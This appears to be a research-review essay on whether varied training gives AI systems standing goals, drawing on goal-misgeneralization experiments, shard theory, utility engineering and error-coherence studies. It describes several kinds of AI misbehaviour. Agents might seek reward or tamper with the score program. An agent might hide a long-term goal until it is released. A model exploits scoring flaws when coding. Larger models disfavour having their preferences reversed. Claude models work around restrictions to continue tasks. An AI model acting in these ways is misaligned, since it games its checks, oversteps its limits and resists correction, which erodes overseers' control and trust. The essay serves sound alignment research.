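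At the end, it selects a few programs that complement each other, runs them all on each new problem and keeps the best answer. On problems with 50 cities, the size used in training, a set of five programs found routes that were on average 5.0% longer than the best possible, compared with 5.5% for the best competing method. With 200 cities, the figures were 11.0% and 14.1%, so the specialised programs also did better on problems larger than those used in training.

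Without the grid, the average excess length across several tests rose from 9.6% to 13.1%. The system judged programs only by their average performance, so it discarded those that were excellent on one kind of problem but poor on others, and ended up with many near-copies. Neural networks are also usually trained on average performance, but a network can hold many rules at once, as the arithmetic results show, so a specialised rule doesn't have to outperform all the others to be kept.

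MOSAIC fits the first two claims of the rival account but not the third. Its programs are specialists, but the system scores them all by the length of the routes they find. It also selects between them by comparing finished routes, which is a simple search over skills. Having more skills to choose from helped considerably. When Gungordu and colleagues took the best route found by the whole pool of programs instead of by just five, the excess length on 50-city problems fell from 5.0% to 3.2%.

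### Search over skills

On the mixed view, a network does something similar internally. It predicts where different sequences of skills would lead and picks one, instead of trying them all in the world. Planning with skills would take much less computation than planning each action. A traveller, for example, can plan to book a flight and get to the airport without planning each step of the walk.

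*Searching for Search* also uses the same example to argue that a search might work mostly with obstacles and partial plans. Almost any long trip requires a flight and a journey to the airport, so a planner can reuse these parts for many destinations. Similarly, a chess player who notices a threat can reject every plan that ignores it. Researchers who looked only for a list of complete plans would miss this kind of search.

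In the lander post, fixed rules determine when the system runs a search, so each search can have its own target and the system as a whole may have none. In the mixed view, a search controls the skills instead, and its current goal determines which ones the system uses.

A third arrangement could behave much like the one the mixed view describes. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* allows that training might favour control, including control at several levels. A higher level would set targets for a lower one and correct it when it drifts, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Such a system could be very persistent without comparing possible futures.

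Some experiments could separate these accounts:

| Test | Skills without search | Search over single actions | Search over skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a skill that the task usually needs | The system fails, or other rules for the same step fill in | There is no separate skill to disable | The system finds a different sequence of skills |
| Change the goal inside the network | It responds well only to goals it has practised | It forms a new plan from single actions | It forms a new sequence of familiar skills |
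| Allow more computation before it acts | It improves little | It improves most on tasks that take many actions | It improves most on tasks that take many skills |

Suppose researchers disable the kitchen robot's ability to chop, and then ask for onion soup. A robot that has only learned to follow "peel" with "chop" will get stuck. A robot that searches over its skills might grate the onion instead, if it can predict that grated onion will work in the soup. The researchers would have to make sure it had never practised this substitution, or it could have learned grating as a separate reaction to being unable to chop.

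They would also have to check how the robot succeeded. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type of arithmetic rule, the model still solved about two-thirds of the affected problems because other rules supported the same answers, not because it planned a way around the damage. Success after losing a skill is evidence of search only if the system reaches the goal by a new route. The evidence is stronger if that route is represented in the network before the system acts on it.

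A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network might represent its plans in a form the researchers' tools can't detect, or an edit might damage other abilities along with the intended one. A fair test would therefore start with a network in which the tools can already find plans, such as the Sokoban agent, and train similar networks on a growing number of games with different goals. If the argument from variety is right, networks trained on more games should be better at planning for goals they weren't trained on, whereas under the rival account they should mainly have more skills.

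## Whether general ability brings a standing goal

Even if training on more games made networks better planners, the fourth step of the argument would still need a reason to think that a planner has a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues assume without argument that a system that searches will have a coherent objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes a useful distinction between the objective that a search inside the system uses to choose between its options and the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Every object has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap's is to act like a bottle cap, but that description is always true and predicts nothing interesting. Saying that an agent's goal is to reach coins predicts where it will go when the coin is somewhere new, and that prediction can be wrong.

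Even an objective found inside a search could be a supplied goal, like a route planner's destination.

### Three tasks and the goals that fit them

Suppose an agent trains on three tasks in a room full of coloured objects and, as in XLand, receives its goal as an input. It scores a point for every second in which the stated goal holds. Several different things that it might have learned to do would earn it a high score:

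| What the agent has learned to do | "Hold the yellow sphere" | "Stand on the orange floor" | "Keep the black cube off the ramp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the yellow sphere | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Follow a separate rule for each stated goal | High score | High score | High score |
| Do what the stated goal says | High score | High score | High score |
| Get the highest score | High score | High score | High score |

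An agent that always goes for the yellow sphere does badly on two of the tasks, so training will weaken that tendency. Adding more tasks would rule out other narrow targets in the same way. It would also make it inefficient to learn a separate rule for each stated goal, unless the goals share skills. But even a million tasks of this kind couldn't distinguish an agent that pursues the stated goal from one that pursues the highest score, because the score rises exactly when the stated goal is met.

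Only a task in which the stated goal and the score require different actions can distinguish an agent that follows the goal from one that pursues the score. Suppose a fourth task again asks for the yellow sphere, but a mistake in the scoring program gives two points a second for standing in a certain corner. An agent that follows the stated goal holds the sphere and earns one point a second, while an agent that pursues the score goes to the corner. The designers can use this task to test which kind of agent they have, but training on it will reinforce going to the corner, because the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the score. Displaying a false score would help them weed out agents that pursue the displayed number, but not agents that pursue the number used in training. So training on varied tasks favours neither goal if the scoring is always accurate, and favours pursuing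 the score if the scoring is sometimes wrong.

The tie matters because only a high score is clearly a standing goal. An agent that follows stated goals has nothing to do when nobody states one. An agent that pursues a high score could keep pursuing it wherever it expects to be scored, and it would gain by tampering with the program that records the score.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But following the stated goal seems at least as simple when the agent receives that goal directly and never sees its score, as with the first XLand agent.

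### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then moved it to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles on their way to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Earlier measurements by Cobbe and colleagues indicate that 100,000 levels are more than enough for an agent to play well on new ones. This agent learned how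 to move without learning to seek the coin, because the coin's position was the one thing that never varied across the training levels.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

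The problem was harder to fix in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and made the region larger. Agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a reliable place to find cheese. A few tasks that separate two targets may therefore be enough in one game but not in another.

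Sometimes the training tasks don't determine which target an agent learns to pursue. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Nothing in the tasks had favoured colour over shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the learning algorithm.

These agents may not have had goals in any strong sense. A habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles would explain the CoinRun result, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned search. They propose a test for goal-directed behaviour, which uses an agent's path through a small grid to estimate whether it was heading for some square or following an arbitrary policy. The test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that reliably went to the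 wrong square, and 7% to one that had memorised a single route. But because the test uses only the path, it can't distinguish a plan from a stored reaction for every square.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Perhaps there is no fact about whether the CoinRun agent "really" has a goal, but the facts that matter for safety are about its behaviour, such as whether it turns back for a coin it has passed.

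Even within one agent, different parts can learn different targets from the same reward. The learning method trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to favour moving right, even though the critic guiding its training favoured walls.

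The nearest thing to a standing goal appeared in a game where agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Pursuing keys it had no use for looks like a lasting drive, though a very simple one, since a learned reaction to the sight of a key would produce the same behaviour.

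Later researchers have also tried to correct an agent's goal without giving it new rewards. *CoinRun* describes a method called ACE, in which the agent keeps learning on levels where the coin has been moved but gets no reward information there. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Unscored new situations can therefore help settle an ambiguous goal, at least if the designers supply a method for doing so.

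### Minds built around one goal

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes the kind of mind that many arguments about AI risk assume. Its outermost layer serves one goal that never changes and selects which of the system's abilities to use. People in this debate call such a system a wrapper mind. Its skill at a task comes from those abilities rather than from the goal. A wrapper mind that wants paperclips and is good at chess must have a routine for winning at chess, because a desire for paperclips contains no information about which moves to make.

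Humans can plan across many areas of life, but their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. The abilities that set humans apart from other apes seem to be general tools that serve many goals. If those tools work without a fixed goal, general ability doesn't require one, and it is unclear why training would add one.

According to one reply to the post, shifting goals tend to become stable because stable goals have more influence over the future. In its example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Or the two could agree on a lasting compromise to avoid undoing each other's work.

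This is a good argument about agents that already care about the future and can change themselves. It explains how several standing goals could turn into one, but not how a system with only supplied goals would acquire a first standing goal. For example, locking in tomorrow's destination would not help a navigation unit reach Paris today.

Thane Ruthenis tries to fill this gap in *In defense of wrapper minds* by arguing from the variety of training environments. Ruthenis grants that a calculator doesn't need a goal and that learned heuristics are often faster than planning. But suppose training keeps moving an agent between very different environments, including entirely new ones. Any substitute for the rewarded goal will fail somewhere, as running right fails when the coin moves. Only aiming at the rewarded goal itself works everywhere. Other goals would sometimes lower the score, so training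 would gradually remove them too.

In the comments, Ruthenis argues that whatever produces new heuristics for unfamiliar environments needs a target, and that training will keep correcting that target. With enough variety in training, Ruthenis expects the maze agent to look for cheese instead of heading for the corner, and the experimental results moved in that direction.

A commenter replied that training can change what an agent knows without changing what it pursues. An agent could know exactly how the scoring works and use that knowledge only to avoid being corrected. The commenter also thought the argument was nearly circular, since "enough" variety seemed to mean whatever amount produced the predicted result. That amount might be a trillion episodes, and an agent might settle on some other goal within the first million. Ruthenis accepts that real training only approximates the ideal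 and may stop halfway, as it did with humans, but still expects it to push agents in this direction.

Another commenter asked why a network would store the rewarded goal. It could save space by producing "win this game of Go" when it faces a Go board and something else in other settings. Ruthenis asked what would then produce the right target in an unfamiliar setting. For a system that receives instructions, the instruction can supply the target. Ruthenis's argument works best when training rewards the same thing everywhere, such as cheese. When the stated goal changes from task to task, the tasks have in common only that the agent should pursue the stated goal, or should score highly. Varied training could then make an agent pursue the goals it is given very reliably without giving it a standing goal.

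### Many drives, and how they might merge

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope start from how reward works rather than from what would be ideal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains their view. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this builds up an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. Turner and Pope call these influences shards and think that human values consist of them.

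An advantage of applying the theory to trained networks is that it doesn't require a system to represent the reward. It fits the agent that kept collecting keys, because picking up a key had so often come before a reward. Ruthenis agrees that shards describe a real stage in how values form, but argues that no fixed collection of them could cope with every new environment. The first commenter replied that a collection of shards could call on a general planner whenever it met something unfamiliar, store the heuristics the planner produced, and carry on as before. One shard might prompt the agent, in strange surroundings, to think about how to get back to familiar ones. The system would then contain a general search, but its drives would control how the search was used.

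Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, a household robot might have separate drives to stack plates, pair shoes and straighten books. If it came to treat all three as cases of keeping things tidy, that broader goal would also apply to the unfinished jigsaw on the table, which none of the earlier drives covered. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad goals that would give it a reason to take over.

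But drives can conflict without merging. The robot could act on whichever drive is stronger at the moment, as people often do. Old values can also limit a new one. Another answer to nostalgebraist imagines a person whose everyday rules, such as not stealing and not killing, don't help them choose between charities. They adopt utilitarianism for that purpose, find it conflicts with their old rules elsewhere, and then amend it, restrict it to certain questions or reject it. After this careful reflection, the person may have more values than before. The coin and maze experiments can't show which outcome is more likely in AI systems, because each agent earned reward for only one thing.

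### When different motives earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from late 2025, puts these possibilities into one framework. A pattern inside a network gains influence during training if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. The post imagines a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another model. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

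- The agent might seek reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- It might want something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and seek reward so that developers will release it with that goal intact.
- It might have a mixture of narrower drives, such as one to pass tests and one to please the rater.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these agents could behave identically in training and very differently after release. This extends the tie in the three-task example to goals unrelated to the tasks. A reward-seeker and an agent that secretly wants paperclips would both pass any test used in training, provided each is competent and knows what training rewards.

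The original post gives a reason to expect variety to work against narrow drives. Suppose an agent has no drive suited to a new training environment but knows what would score well there. Training will then strengthen any broader motive that leads it to act on that knowledge. The more often this happens, the more influence the broader motive gains.

However, this depends on how many ways the agent is scored, not on how many tasks it meets. The post points out that developers might use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one drive for each would be enough. A million programming problems that all reward passing tests could leave an agent with a single drive to pass tests. The number of scoring methods therefore matters as well as N and K, and it could be very small even when both are large. Narrow drives may also be faster, because the agent doesn't have to reason from a general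 goal to each action, but a general goal may take fewer parameters to represent.

The post also cites a model trained by Anthropic researchers that tried to exploit flaws in the scoring when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. A motive can therefore be strong in one context and absent in another. But the follow-up acknowledges that the framework leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, and that this reflection might be their main cause. If so, Ngo's process could matter more than anything training selects directly.

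### Language models as simulators

Language models learn from more varied material than any game-playing agent. During pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict text by authors with incompatible aims. A network that pursued the aims of one side in an argument would be bad at predicting the other side, so variety removes narrow targets here as well. A general ability to work out who is writing and continue as that person would fits all the text.

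On the simulator view, a language model is something like a novelist, who can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. It can produce many characters with goals but holds none of those goals itself. Anthropic calls its version of this view the persona selection model and credits the idea to earlier writers such as janus and Shanahan. After pretraining, developers train the model further to act as one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

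The simulator view would explain how a system could have learned from so many goals without acquiring one, but it doesn't rule out standing goals in practice. If the Assistant tried to protect its own values in every conversation, users would face a standing goal, whether it belonged to the character or to the network. The only way to tell which would be to get the model to play another character, because a goal that belonged to the Assistant would then disappear. If the goal remained, that would count against the simulator view.

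Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves open whether the later training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. It adds that longer and more intensive later training might make models less like characters, and that the scale of this training had already grown substantially during 2025. Much of it uses rewards on software tasks, which is the kind of training the argument from variety is about. The simulator view is therefore most convincing for models that have had little of this training.

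### Preferences that form a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

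One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. If a model chose between each pair at random, any three outcomes would have a 25% chance of forming a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The researchers also fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

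P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If a parrot has a value of 1 and a bicycle 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.125, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The fitted values predicted choices better in larger models. The researchers could also estimate these values from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

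A model can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them, just as a film critic can rank 500 films without trying to get any of them made. Mazeika and colleagues ran two further tests that come closer to measuring pursuit. In the first, they described 20 small scenarios in which each starting point led to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models valued the starting points more in line with the endings they were likely to lead to, as an agent would if it treated them as means to an end. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. In the second, they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

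These results show that large models rank outcomes consistently across many questions, which is hard to reconcile with a collection of unrelated reactions. But in every test, the models only answered questions. No test required a model to give up anything or take a series of actions to bring about an outcome it ranked highly, and nobody checked whether it would do so unprompted. Larger models also ranked having their own preferences reversed lower than smaller models did, as one would expect of an agent protecting a standing goal. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

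The results also fit the simulator view, because a model simulating a coherent character would show consistent preferences. More capable models had preferences more similar to one another, which the researchers suspect comes from overlapping pretraining data. The study compared models of different sizes and abilities, so it can't show whether more varied training makes preferences more consistent.

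### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

A study from early 2026 seems to point the other way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For programming tasks, the researchers counted which tests the model's code passed. The measure is easiest to follow for a single test:

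| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The best model at programming in the table has the most incoherent errors, because it fails only occasionally. With many tests, the incoherence measure depends on whether a model fails the same tests each time. A model that always fails the same ten tests out of 100 scores 0% on this measure, whereas one with a 10% chance of failing each test scores 90%.

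Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, programming and questions about safety. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. This difference may still reflect the questions more than the models, if long reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible.

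Within one model family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

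The paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a nearly perfect model can be almost completely incoherent. In the imitation experiment, the smaller networks were off target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the study measured.

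Error-incoherence is weak evidence for or against a standing goal. A model that always gives the wrong capital for Australia makes a consistent error but has no goal of misleading anyone, while a burglar who tries a different window every night has a constant goal and varied behaviour. The study measured distance from the right answer to a supplied task, so it would miss any goal that doesn't affect the answer. Averaging several attempts also lowers error-incoherence, because it reduces variance but not bias. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%, and averaging ten attempts at a time lowers it to 23% without changing the model.

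The study is more informative about whether models can carry out long plans. A standing goal is dangerous only if the system can keep working towards it, and errors that build up over many steps would make that harder. Hägele and colleagues note that a system acting in the world often can't undo its mistakes, so it can't average over several attempts. They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. They didn't test this possibility, because their tasks had clear right answers.

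### Persistence past a restriction

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around a restriction to continue a task during tests and internal use. Soares expects this kind of persistence from capable systems, but it occurred within tasks the models had been given, so it doesn't show that they had a standing goal.

If a restriction is part of what the user or developer asked for, a model that gets around it isn't following the stated goal. It might be following a habit of trying another way whenever something fails, which training on hard tasks would often reward. It might also be pursuing a high score or a finished task in every setting, which would be a standing goal, though it would look different from task to task.

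Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a model midway through a task that the task has been cancelled and nobody will score the result. A model that seeks a score should stop, while one that seeks finished tasks should carry on, although a strong enough habit could also keep a model working. Better evidence of a standing goal would be a model that kept steering towards the same outcome in many unrelated tasks, using methods it had never practised, when neither the instructions nor the scoring favoured that outcome.
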